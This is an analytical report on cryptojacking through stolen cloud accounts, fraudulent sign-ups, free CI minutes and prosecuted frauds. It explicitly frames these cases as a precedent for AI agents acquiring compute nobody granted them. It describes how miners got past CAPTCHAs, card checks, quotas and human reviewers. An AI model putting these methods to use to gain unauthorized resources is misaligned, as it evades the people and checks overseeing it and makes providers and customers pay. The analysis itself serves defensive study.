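# Cryptomining on hijacked cloud accounts as a precedent for unauthorized compute acquisition

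## Cloud accounts, cryptocurrency mining and the points where a provider can refuse

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. For more than a decade, miners have done this on computers rented out by cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They use stolen customer accounts, free trials and accounts opened under false pretences, and someone else pays the bill. Providers run automated checks against this and other abuse, and the cases show where those checks held and where they failed. The cases are now also relevant to AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Such an agent could also try to obtain computing power that nobody granted it, and it would meet many of the same checks.

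### Renting a machine

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a service in which customers can obtain computing power "automatically without requiring human interaction" with the provider. The supply often looks unlimited to customers, and the service meters each customer's use. At the most basic level of service, customers can run arbitrary software. The definition does not include a step where customers explain what they will use the machines for.

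A customer sends a request that specifies the type of machine, how many are needed and the region, which is a group of data centres in one area. The request includes a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves it comes from an account holder. The provider's software checks that the credential is valid, that its permissions cover the request and that the request would not take the account over its limit. If all three checks pass, the machines start. They are usually virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server that behave like separate computers. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that Micah Walter, a solutions architect at AWS, tried the company's new sign-up and had a project ready within seconds. A few minutes later his coding agent had put a small web service online, and he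 had not written any permission rules.

The lookup shows that the sender holds a valid key, but not whether the sender owns it or what they intend to do with it. Permissions limit which keys are useful for mining. Microsoft, in an analysis of cryptojacking that uses mining rates from February 2023, notes that a miner needs a credential whose role allows the creation of virtual machines, or one that leads to an account with that role. A company that gives this role to fewer accounts has fewer keys that a miner could use.

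A quota limits how much of a resource one account may run at once. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, AWS sets a default quota for each region when a customer opens an account, and requests that would exceed it fail. EC2, the company's service for renting virtual machines, measures these quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs). A post on AWS's help forum, *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, gives the example of a 256-vCPU quota, which allows 32 machines with eight vCPUs each. The post also reproduces an older AWS list on which the default for ordinary machines was 1,152 vCPUs, enough for 144 such machines, with a warning that new accounts may start lower. Because each region has its own quota, an account's total limit is the sum of its quotas in all the regions open to it. Microsoft has observed intruders who could not raise a quota using up what remained in several regions.

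Customers can request higher quotas. AWS states in *How do I increase the service quota of my Amazon EC2 resources?* that it reviews every request for a higher EC2 quota, but does not say there whether people or software do the reviewing. Azure also reviews increases, and some require a support ticket, so requesting one is risky for an intruder. Some intruders still do, and Microsoft has seen quota increases up to a month before the intruder's machines appeared.

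Cloud customers pay for metered use, so a month's price isn't known until the use has happened, and the provider then needs time to turn meter readings into charges. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists a delay of typically less than a day but sometimes more than 24 hours. An ordinary budget only sends the customer messages, and these lag as well. On AWS, further costs can build up before the notice arrives, according to company documentation cited in a reply in the forum thread *charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*.

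In 2026 both companies introduced spending limits that can stop some services, but both limits are narrow. Google's spend cap covers four services, two for AI models and two that run customers' code on demand. It does not pause virtual machines that are already running, which continue to accrue charges. AWS's spend limit starts at $20 a month and does stop a project's machines, but according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options* it is available only with the new, simplified sign-up. Customers who need fine-grained permissions or the full range of services, as large companies generally do, have to use the "advanced" sign-up, which lacks the limit.

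Cloud contracts typically divide security duties under a rule called shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the platform and the customer secures its own accounts and workloads (the programs running on rented machines). Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company looks after the buildings, the hardware and the layer that divides servers into virtual machines, while an EC2 customer looks after the operating system, the applications and the permissions. If someone starts a miner with a customer's own key, the customer is responsible for noticing it and usually has to pay the bill. Google Cloud runs a programme that helps cover the cost of undetected mining for premium customers of its security product, provided that they have followed its advice on detection. Even so, a provider loses less when a customer pays for the stolen hours than when a miner abuses a free trial,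 which is a reason for caution when providers describe how hard they look for miners.

### Why miners want other people's machines

Mining is how many cryptocurrencies create new coins and confirm transactions. In proof-of-work mining, a miner combines a batch of recent transactions with an arbitrary number and runs them through a hash function, a formula that produces a number nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result is below a set target, the miner can add the batch to the public ledger and collect new coins. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Failed guesses don't help the miner choose the next one, so success depends only on how many guesses a machine makes. Over the long run, a machine that makes *h* of the network's *H* guesses per second can be expected to earn a fraction *h*/*H* of the rewards.

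For one rented machine that fraction is tiny, and a win could take years. Miners therefore join a mining pool, a server that splits the work among many machines and divides the reward according to each one's contribution. The income is then small but steady, and any spare processor earns something. Graphics processors earn far more than ordinary ones. Microsoft's figures for one currency, Ethereum Proof of Work, put an Nvidia A100 at 175 million guesses a second and the smaller T4 at about 25 million. The machines hardly need to communicate with one another, and if the provider switches one off, the miner loses only that machine's guesses.

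Microsoft says that mining on cloud processors "is not financially viable if one is paying for the compute used". It cites fees of more than $300,000 in attacks it observed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Microsoft doesn't report what the mining earned. The claim is still probably true. Cloud customers pay retail prices for general-purpose hardware, and they compete for the same rewards as miners who own chips built only for mining. If mining on rented hardware were profitable, honest miners would already have rented the idle machines.

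An honest miner who rents a cloud machine loses money because the rent is more than the machine earns. A thief keeps the earnings and leaves the rent to someone else, so each extra machine and each extra hour adds to the thief's profit until someone stops the mining.

### Four routes in, and where each can fail

Mining cryptocurrency on a free trial is called freejacking, and the provider bears the cost. Trial limits cap the loss on each account, so a miner who wants more compute needs more accounts. AWS, for example, gives new customers up to $200 in credits over at most six months and suspends the account when the credits or the time runs out.

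Other miners open an ordinary paid account with a false identity or someone else's card and never intend to pay the bill. The provider is likely to bear the loss here too, but the miner is limited by the account's quota and the payment due date rather than by a trial allowance.

A stolen customer account comes with its owner's history, permissions and quotas, and the owner gets the bill. Microsoft considers the misuse of stolen accounts harder to spot than trial abuse, because the intruder acts through a legitimate user's account.

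The remaining route needs no account. An intruder exploits flawed software on a customer's server and starts a miner there. Google Cloud lists such flaws among the main ways in, along with weak or stolen credentials, misconfiguration and stolen tokens. Servers often hold credentials for the account they belong to, and an intruder who finds them can take over the account and order new machines. Under AWS's new sign-up, any code in a project can by default access all the other resources in that project, so a flaw in one program exposes them too.

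A provider can refuse these routes at four points. First, it can turn people away when they open an account. To prevent fraud, AWS asks new customers for an existing login such as a Google or GitHub account, a code sent by email and contact details, and it sometimes places a one-dollar hold on a payment card. Second, the provider can reject a request whose credential or permissions are insufficient. Third, it can refuse to supply resources above a quota. Fourth, it can stop a workload that is already running.

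| Route (who usually bears the cost) | Opening an account | Authorizing a request | Reaching a quota | While the workload runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial (provider) | Main chance to refuse | Little help: the account is the miner's own | Low ceiling, and the credit runs out | Can stop it |
| Account opened by deceit (provider) | Main chance to refuse | Little help: the account is the miner's own | Ceiling, and review of any increase | Can stop it |
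| Stolen customer account (customer) | Too late: the real customer passed it | Helps if the login needs a second proof or the permissions are narrow | The victim's ceiling, and review of any increase | Can stop it |
| Break-in on a running server (customer) | Does not arise | Does not arise: the intruder orders nothing | Does not arise: the machine is already running | Only chance to refuse |

The running workload is the only point where a provider can act against every route to unauthorized compute, but the shared responsibility model leaves most of the work there to the customer.

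### One invented Saturday

The following invented case separates delays that reports of real cases can combine into one figure. At 02:00 on a Saturday, an intruder signs in to a company's cloud account with a stolen key. At 02:20, a hundred machines begin mining, sixty in the region where the company operates and forty in a region it has never used. At 05:20, the provider's software emails a warning. The administrator reads it at 09:00 and has deleted the sixty machines by 09:20, but she does not find the other forty until 17:20.

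Start-up time runs from the intruder's first access to the first running miner, which took twenty minutes in this case. Detection lag runs from then until the provider or the customer gets the first alert, which took three hours. Stopping lag runs from that alert until the last unwanted workload ends, which took twelve hours.

Most of the loss comes after the alert. A hundred machines mined for three hours before it, for a total of 300 machine-hours. Afterwards, sixty of them ran for four more hours and forty for twelve more, for a total of 720. At a made-up price of $3 per machine-hour, the company owes $900 for the mining before the alert and $2,160 for the mining after it.

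Now suppose the provider improves its software and the email goes out at 03:20, cutting the detection lag from three hours to one. The company still saves nothing, because the administrator doesn't read her email until nine. The email just waits two hours longer to be read.

An alert stops spending only if a person or program acts on it. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes how Google offers separate tools for flagging unusual spending and cutting off the service. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how customers can also connect the two steps themselves, by having a budget notification switch off billing for a project, which terminates every service in it.

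Cutting off everything suspicious at once would also cut off false alarms, the legitimate workloads or customers that a check marks as abusive. A scientific simulation can load its processors as heavily as a miner does, and Google Cloud advises customers to label projects that do such work to help distinguish them from mining. Help Net Security raises a similar concern about AWS's spend limit, because the traffic that makes an application worth keeping online also uses up its budget, and AWS has not specified what a halt does to a live public service.

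In the invented case, the intruder could not have run any miners if the stolen key had lacked permission to create machines. A lower quota would have limited the intruder to perhaps ten machines instead of a hundred. The 05:20 email recorded the theft while the administrator was asleep. Each check in the documented cases can be judged the same way, by whether it prevented the mining, limited it or merely recorded it.

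## Free trials and the checks on new accounts

On a free trial the account is the miner's own, so the provider's main chance to refuse comes at sign-up.

### What providers ask of new customers

Providers want to know whether an applicant is a real person, already has an account, and can pay. They can't observe any of this through a web form, so they rely on indirect checks.

Providers usually use a CAPTCHA to check that a new user is a real person. This is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking the spiral galaxy out of several pictures. Some providers also ask for a phone number. Microsoft Azure asks for a phone number and a payment card that isn't prepaid, which Microsoft says it uses to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots".

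A provider can check whether an applicant already has an account by looking for details shared with existing accounts, such as an email address, a phone number, a payment card or the network address the application came from. The check works better when the detail is harder to replace. Anyone can create another email address for free, but getting another payment card usually takes more effort.

Providers also use the card to test payment. Google Cloud places a temporary hold of up to a dollar on it, and AWS sometimes does the same. The bank's approval of the hold shows that the card works, but it doesn't prove that the applicant owns the card or will pay a later bill. It doesn't prove that the applicant is new either, unless the provider compares the card with those on its other accounts.

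Google also limits its Google Cloud trial to $300 in credit over 90 days, once per customer. Trial customers cannot add graphics processors or request a higher quota. The trial terms allow up to eight processor cores at once and forbid mining.

Checks like these were once much rarer. Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar of the security firm Bishop Fox tested 150 services that offered computing power or a place to run code. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014), two-thirds of the services verified only an email address. Ragan and Salazar wrote software to create email addresses and click confirmation links, gathered hundreds of machines on some services and tried out mining on them. By then Amazon had also started to require a card and a text message. But smaller companies were renting Amazon's machines and giving them away in trials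 without those checks, so a miner could get an Amazon machine from a reseller, which then owed Amazon for it. Ragan accepted that attackers could get around the extra checks too, but he still wanted them because they make each account more expensive to open.

### Mining on build services

Platforms such as GitHub and GitLab store programmers' code. They also offer continuous integration (CI), building and testing a program on their own machines whenever someone changes it. A CI service therefore has to run strangers' code, and a legitimate build can load a processor as heavily as a cryptocurrency miner does. Many of these services gave every user some free build time.

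Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robbery on DevOps*, searched GitHub repositories and build logs for details that a miner has to specify, such as the address of a mining pool or of the wallet that receives the coins. They found 1,974 cases of mining on 11 platforms, which they grouped into 30 campaigns. Some mining jobs lasted up to 33 months, and the miners changed their methods as the platforms added protections. Total revenue was over $20,000 a month. The 1,974 cases are a minimum, because this search would miss a miner who hid both the pool and the wallet.

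The campaign that became known as PURPLEURCHIN did this by sending its mining traffic through its own relay. Morin (2022) described it that October in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, written for Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software. The group mined on free accounts at GitHub, at Heroku, which hosts web applications, and at Buddy, another build service.

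The group automated nearly all the work. One program registered the accounts. It changed its network address between registrations, operated an ordinary web browser with simulated mouse movements and keystrokes, and collected the confirmation emails from the group's own mail server. Morin also found signs that it could solve CAPTCHAs. Other programs then created a code repository in the new account and started a build, which launched thirty or more copies of a miner. The group used each repository for only a day or two. Some repositories disappeared while Sysdig was watching, but Morin couldn't tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the free time.

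Most of the sign-up tests worked as designed here, but the miners still passed them. They used a real browser and different network addresses, and someone received the emails. Only the CAPTCHA tested whether the user was a person, and software could solve it.

### How many accounts?

Morin reports 2,000 accounts on Heroku, 900 on Buddy and "more than 30" on GitHub, and she lists 42 GitHub usernames. Some press reports gave the GitHub figure as 300, but The Hacker News (2023) and TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials* used the original number.

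All of these figures turned out to be far too low. In January 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. It had collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's container data and access logs, and found over 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, fifty times Sysdig's figure. Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra and places it in South Africa. The earliest trace of the group's activity dates from August 2019, though Unit 42 also says, with medium confidence, that operations began early in 2020. On either date, the group had been active for more than two years when Sysdig described it.

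The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 counted three new GitHub accounts in September 2022, 1,652 in October and 20,725 in November. The November total averages 691 accounts a day, or roughly one every two minutes. Unit 42 also says that the group created three to five accounts a minute at its peak, which is six to ten times faster. At that speed, it would have reached November's total in three to five days. Either the program ran in bursts or the count misses many accounts, which is possible because Unit 42 warns that it had limited visibility and that its count is not comprehensive. The peak rate shows how fast accounts could get through GitHub's sign-up page, but extrapolating from it would greatly overstate the size of the campaign that Unit 42 could confirm.

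Sysdig had published the group's usernames and server addresses on 25 October, but this evidently didn't stop the group, whose new GitHub accounts rose more than twelvefold in the following month. One possible reason is that Heroku, which hosted most of its known accounts, was about to end its free plans. Unit 42 doesn't make this connection, and suggests instead that the group chose GitHub because accounts were easier to create there.

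Unit 42 found that simple image analysis was enough to solve GitHub's CAPTCHA, but it didn't measure how often the method worked. The number of accounts the group opened doesn't show the success rate either, because the group could have made up for a 90% failure rate by trying ten times as often.

Card checks also failed in some cases. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the group had opened them with false or stolen card details, used paid resources and ignored the bill. One of the largest balances it found was $190. Unit 42 suspects that others were much larger, but the only reason it gives is the scale of the campaign. Debts of this size come from many small accounts, whereas in the Parks fraud one customer persuaded providers to extend him far more credit.

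### What a free account is worth

Morin estimates that each free GitHub account the group created cost GitHub $15 a month, and that free accounts elsewhere cost their providers $7 to $10. She also estimates that a miner who earned $137 this way would use about $103,000 of GitHub's resources. The $137 appears to have been the price of one coin of Monero, a cryptocurrency popular with cryptojackers.

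GitHub allowed each free account 2,000 build minutes a month, or about 33 hours, on a machine with two cores. At $15 per account, $103,000 of computing would take nearly 6,900 accounts, each using its full monthly allowance, which fits Morin's statement that the miner would need several thousand. Together they would run for about 229,000 hours, or 26 years on a single machine. The miner would earn two cents per account, and GitHub would give up about $750 of computing for every dollar the miner earned.

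The estimate assumes that every account uses its whole allowance and that the miner mines Monero, whereas PURPLEURCHIN was mining less valuable coins such as Tidecoin. Most importantly, Morin values each minute at the retail price of GitHub's cheapest paid Linux machine. GitHub's own cost is probably well below that, and close to nothing if the machine would otherwise have been idle. If the real cost were a fifth of the retail price, the $103,000 would fall to about $21,000 and the ratio to 150 to one. The published figure is the retail price of a hypothetical theft, and GitHub never reported such a loss.

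The two cents deserve more attention than the $103,000, because a sign-up check only has to make opening an account cost the miner more than the account will earn. A miner who wants money will then stop. For an account worth two cents, even a very small cost would be enough.

Under Morin's assumptions, the 20,725 accounts from November would have earned about $410 in total. That is very little for such an elaborate operation, so Morin considered other motives. The group might have been practising before moving to more valuable coins, preparing to take over the ledger of a small cryptocurrency, or covering for some other attack. Unit 42 later found that the group had automated the sale of its coins on several exchanges, which makes ordinary profit the likelier motive. Once the group had built the software, it could add another thousand accounts for almost nothing.

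A larger free allowance can make mining more worthwhile. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes a miner who got free access to Vertex AI, Google's service for building AI models, through courses on the teaching site Coursera. The miner, whom Clark believes to be in Indonesia, created fake accounts automatically and started dozens of machines from each, in several regions. Clark, who also works for Sysdig, guesses that each machine earned a dollar or two before the free allowance ran out.

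If that guess is right, one account was worth tens of dollars, about a thousand times as much as a free GitHub account. A miner earning that much per account can buy a phone number or a stolen card for each one and still make a profit. Clark reports that attackers already use websites that generate card details and temporary phone numbers.

The guess may be too high. Clark says the machines came with graphics processors, but the order he reproduces is for machines with six ordinary cores and no graphics processor. He doesn't give the number of fake accounts or a total loss. For comparison, he cites a loss of $53 per dollar earned in the PURPLEURCHIN case, which doesn't match the $750 implied by Morin's figures. Even so, dozens of six-core machines have far more than the eight cores Google now allows in its own trial. As with the resellers of 2014, the miner got a large provider's machines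 through another company's free offer.

### Cards, allowances and the end of free plans

Providers had begun to change their terms well before Sysdig's report. The small build service LayerCI pointed out in *Crypto miners are killing free CI* that the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, which made it worthwhile to attack free plans full-time. In May 2021, The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* listed ten affected services.

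Their responses differed. Microsoft had stopped granting free Azure Pipelines build time to open-source projects in February, and directed free users to GitHub, where staff were putting more work into detecting abuse. CircleCI, according to an overview on DEV Community, had a whole team finding and removing miners. Two smaller services, Sourcehut and Travis CI, intended to end their free plans. Sourcehut had tried detection, but miners used dozens of accounts to evade it, and honest users waited in long queues.

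Charging money didn't always deter miners either. An engineer at CodeShip, another build service, told The Record that miners sometimes paid its small fees because its accounts were much cheaper than renting from AWS directly. A cheap plan can still be profitable for miners if it lets them run machines at full load.

GitLab left the most detailed record. GitLab (2021) announced that from 17 May new free users would have to provide a valid payment card to run builds on its machines, and it extended the rule to trial users a week later. It verified the card with a one-dollar hold. In July it also applied a quota of 50,000 minutes to public projects in newly created accounts, which is still more than one machine can use running nonstop for a month. Other changes ensured that blocking a user also stopped that user's builds. GitLab said it would "never fully solve platform abuse".

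Less than four months later, the GitLab staff proposal *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse by storing non-identifying credit card meta data* recorded that the card check had helped at first but that mining was rising again. Some miners were using one card to validate many accounts. GitLab had tested whether each card worked but kept no details that would let staff recognise it later, so it couldn't tell whether an applicant was new. The remedy was to store the last four digits, the card type and the time of validation, so that staff could find and block all the accounts behind one card. GitLab assigned one engineer to the job for about a month.

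Heroku stopped offering free computing altogether. In late August 2022, it announced that its free plans would end on 28 November, as Techweez's *Heroku terminates free hosting plans* (2022) reported. Heroku wrote that its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans. The announcement came two months before Sysdig published anything about PURPLEURCHIN, so Sysdig's report can't have prompted the decision. Unit 42 counted more than 100,000 Heroku accounts from a single group, which makes Heroku's complaint believable.

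Ending a free plan certainly ends mining on that plan, but the evidence that better detection reduces mining is much weaker. Neither GitLab's announcement nor Heroku's includes a count of miners before and after the company's changes. GitHub kept its free build time and invested in detection, and one group still opened more than 22,000 accounts there in three months. GitHub may have done better than this number suggests, since Unit 42 counted accounts opened, not hours mined, and GitHub may have closed many of them quickly. The company did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment. A fall in coin prices would also have driven some miners away, whatever the providers did.

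The limits on free computing probably did more than detection. But withdrawing a free plan doesn't necessarily mean that detection failed, since even honest free users cost the provider money. GitLab and Heroku both had reasons besides mining to limit free computing. A separate GitLab proposal discusses removing free build minutes simply because "Free users are costly", and Heroku wanted to concentrate on paying customers.

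Li and colleagues propose a way to keep free build time without identifying the miners. Their software inserts short delays into every build. Mining consists of a long series of tasks with time limits, so the delays hurt it far more than ordinary work. In the team's tests, the delays cut miners' revenue enough to make mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary build jobs took less than 10% longer.

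### What honest users lost

Miners harmed honest users before any provider changed its terms, causing the queues at Sourcehut and intermittent slowdowns at GitLab. The countermeasures then burdened honest users too. According to Heroku, free applications stopped on 28 November 2022 until their owners chose a paid plan, and free databases in personal accounts would be deleted unless the owners upgraded. Paid plans started at $7 a month for running an application and $9 for a database. Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits but had not yet announced the details.

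GitLab's card rule excluded anyone without a card, or unwilling to provide one, whether or not they were mining. They could still store code but could not run builds on GitLab's machines. Neither company's announcement estimates how many honest people the checks would affect. GitLab's *Instance Resiliency*, last reviewed in 2025, does acknowledge that the 2021 measures affect the experience of free and trial users. Leafcloud, a small cloud provider, explains in *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial* that it asks for money up front because of miners, which makes its trial harder for everyone to enter.

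Some users, including a student, objected to the card rule in GitLab's forum thread *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*. One user suggested a compromise that would give people without a card 60 build minutes a month and people with one the full 400. Sixty minutes is enough to try the service, but at Morin's rates it would earn a miner less than a tenth of a cent.

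## Human review of large customers

A miner who wants a few free hours of computing deals only with a provider's software. Getting millions of dollars' worth requires a bigger quota and more credit than a new account gets, so the provider's staff may review the request. Staff don't always stop miners whom the software let through. Two prosecuted miners, Charles Parks and Matthew Ho, each got several million dollars' worth of computing from large providers, even though the providers noticed odd usage and unpaid bills and asked about them.

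### Where people still decide

Staff are most likely to review a customer who asks for a much higher quota, wants to pay later than usual, or has an account that looks fraudulent. A reviewer can ask what the machines are for and judge whether the answer makes sense, which a CAPTCHA or a card check can't do.

Credit matters as much as quota, because if a provider agrees to defer a miner's bill, the miner can keep the machines running while the debt grows.

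Some of the intruders Microsoft observed got quota increases through Azure's review, which can involve a support ticket, up to a month before they started their machines. These requests came from real customers' accounts. The intruders had probably not started mining yet, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object.

The quota request could still have served as an early warning, because it can come weeks before the intruder orders any machines. In one attack that Microsoft charted, the intruder ordered all the machines within three hours, which left the victim very little time to react. Microsoft's investigators look for a quota request early on when they suspect this kind of abuse, and the company advises customers to watch for several increases within a short period and for increases in regions they don't normally use. Microsoft's observations show that review can fail, but it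 doesn't report how many requests its reviewers refused or whether the reviewers were people.

### An online school with no students

The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* describes how Charles Parks, a cryptocurrency influencer from Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers between January and August 2021 without using a stolen account. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of Ether, Litecoin and Monero. Prosecutors did not name the providers. In *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*, DCD infers from the indictment's descriptions that they were probably AWS, which lost $2.5 million, and Microsoft, which lost more than $969,000.

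Parks registered many accounts under various names and email addresses, including addresses from two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. The US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) describes how he then got the providers to approve higher levels of service and deferred billing. He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", but no such company or students existed.

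The story explained why a new customer would need a lot of computing, but it doesn't fit well with the machines he ordered. The indictment, quoted in Toulas's report for the news site BleepingComputer, alleges that Parks repeatedly asked one provider for expensive machines with graphics processors and launched tens of thousands of them. That would be at least two for each student he claimed to have. The comparison is rough, because he launched the machines over several months and may have told the school story to the other provider. Still, a reviewer who compared the order with the explanation would have had good reason to ask more questions.

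Prosecutors say that Parks "deflected inquiries" from the providers about questionable data usage and mounting unpaid balances. They don't say how often the providers asked, what he answered, or how long he had been mining by then. The providers had seen enough to be suspicious, but his accounts kept running while they waited for a good answer.

Asking the account holder works much better when the account is stolen, because a company will say that it never ordered the machines if someone else has its key. Parks was the account holder, so the provider was questioning the thief himself.

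One provider eventually suspended accounts it suspected of fraud, but the same customer returned with new ones. Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks set up five accounts at the company. According to the indictment, he twice began using a new account within a day of the company suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". GitLab had a similar problem with reused payment cards.

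Parks later boasted in a video that he had spent the first ten days of the year on "a really nice crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of it. If that's true, the technical part of the fraud took less than two weeks, and the fraud lasted for months because he managed to stall the providers.

Authorities arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Case*. In August 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes. The judge left the amount of restitution for a later date, so the published sentence doesn't show how much the providers will get back.

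### A borrowed name

Matthew Ho, a Singaporean whose legal name is Ho Jun Jia, first tried to mine cryptocurrency on an AWS account in his own name. He opened it in 2016, and AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022). The next year, he forged American driving licences for users of a dark-web forum, and the forum's owner rewarded him with the personal and card details of 70 people. One of them was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's online American Express account and opened a new AWS account in Merrill's name on 3 November 2017.

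AWS suspended this account for verification several times. Each time, Ho got the documents he needed from Merrill's card account. He also forged a driving licence using a photograph of Merrill he had found online. AWS reviewed the evidence, accepted it and let him continue.

In December, Ho used about $1.87 million of computing. The charges to Merrill's card failed, but Ho persuaded AWS to keep the service running without payment. In January he used another $3.21 million. On 27 January, AWS suspended the account after several emails about the earlier bills failed to reach him.

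The total was about $5.2 million, so November can account for only about $100,000, and his use rose more than tenfold in a month. January accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total, at about $119,000 a day. At that rate, each week AWS waited for an answer cost more than $800,000 at its own prices. The New Paper doesn't give the exact date the charges failed, but AWS could probably have avoided most of the January bill by stopping the account when they failed.

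The account was too large for staff to overlook easily. The US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* alleges that Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest consumers of data usage by volume. It also alleges that Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone discovered the fraud. They may have paid because a cloud bill didn't look strange for someone who runs a game company. Merrill lost nothing because the providers refunded the payments, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022).

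Ho also got about $250,000 of computing from Google in Merrill's name. Another AWS account, in a different man's name, got him only $21 worth. The Star doesn't explain the difference. AWS may have become more careful, or Ho may have abandoned the account.

CoinGeek's *Singapore man indicted in US $5M crypto mining fraud scheme* quotes the indictment's allegation that Ho tricked providers into approving "heightened privileges and benefits" and deflected their inquiries about usage and unpaid balances. Prosecutors used almost the same words about Parks in 2024. They may have reused stock wording, so it is weak evidence of how closely the providers questioned either man. The failed charges and repeated suspensions in Ho's case, and the invented school in Parks's, are better evidence.

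The Register's *US charges Singapore coin miner with conning cloud firms* (2019) lists 14 counts in the American indictment: eight of wire fraud, four of access device fraud and two of aggravated identity theft. These were only allegations, but Ho pleaded guilty to 12 charges in Singapore in March 2022. The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) values the computing he obtained from AWS and Google at $5.4 million, which is consistent with the American figure of more than $5 million. In June 2022, a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison for these crimes and a drug offence, noting that he had paid nothing back.

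### Would checking their identities have stopped them?

An identity check compares an applicant with a document or record. Such a check would have shown that Parks was a real man who ran real companies. He lied about his purpose and his intention to pay, neither of which a passport or company registration reveals.

Knowing who he was would have been more useful after the first suspension. If the provider had verified the person behind every account and compared each new applicant with the people it had suspended, it could have refused his next account. Verifying only a company or email address would not have been enough, since a new one is easy to get. The comparison would not have caught him at another provider unless the two shared their lists of suspended customers.

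Ho's history suggests that a determined miner who is turned away will come back under someone else's name. After AWS barred him under his own name, he returned under Merrill's. The ban made it harder to return, since he had to commit identity theft, but it also led him to a name far better suited to getting credit. An unemployed man asking for a million dollars of computing on credit would look suspicious, while the co-founder of a large game company might not.

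AWS repeatedly checked the identity Ho gave, and he passed because many of the documents he supplied were genuine. They showed that Marc Merrill existed and had a credit card, but not that he was the person sending them. To find that out, AWS would have had to reach the real Merrill through a channel Ho didn't control, such as Riot Games' public phone number. The reports mention only emails, which went to an address Ho had set up.

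Payment is harder to fake than an explanation. Parks left bills unpaid, and the charges to Merrill's card failed once they became large. Both men put off paying by asking for more time. A provider that required payment of the last bill before supplying more machines would not have had to judge whether either man was honest.

Some leniency toward customers who haven't paid makes commercial sense. Suppose ten new customers each run up a bill of $100,000, and serving each of them costs the provider $70,000. If three never pay, the other seven bring in $700,000, which exactly covers the cost of serving all ten. In this example, the provider breaks even when 30% of the applicants it approves are frauds, and it gives up $30,000 of profit for each honest customer it turns away.

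The calculation changes if frauds use more compute than honest customers, and miners have a strong incentive to do so. If a fraudulent customer runs up ten times the usual bill, serving that customer costs $700,000, more than the profit on 23 honest ones. The provider then loses money overall if more than about 4% of its applicants are frauds. Leniency is therefore reasonable for small debts but expensive when a customer can keep adding machines. A provider can limit its losses by freezing the quota of any customer who is behind on payments, which still gives honest customers time to pay.

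Two prosecutions can't show how often human review fails, because there is usually no court case when a reviewer turns a miner away. Parks committed his fraud in 2021 and Ho in 2017 and 2018, and the providers may have tightened their procedures since. The cases do show that people at very large providers could keep approving a fraudulent customer for months after the warning signs appeared.

### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

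The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January of that year to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The idea comes from a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that each provider would need a customer identification program and would be responsible for its foreign resellers. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the name for similar duties in other industries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which made the proposal, listed fraud and theft among the risks that such checks address.

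Providers would have to keep track of every customer's identity but verify it only for foreign customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. The verification requirement wouldn't have applied to Parks, who is from Nebraska. Ho was foreign but claimed to be a Californian, so it would have applied to him only if the provider had first discovered that this was false.

The proposal might do more against freejacking. Its definition of a cloud service includes free trials, as Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) points out. A foreign group like PURPLEURCHIN would need a separate, convincing identity for each of its thousands of accounts, and even a cheap forgery would cost more than a free GitHub account could earn. This assumes that the definition covers build services. Honest foreign users would also have to prove their identities.

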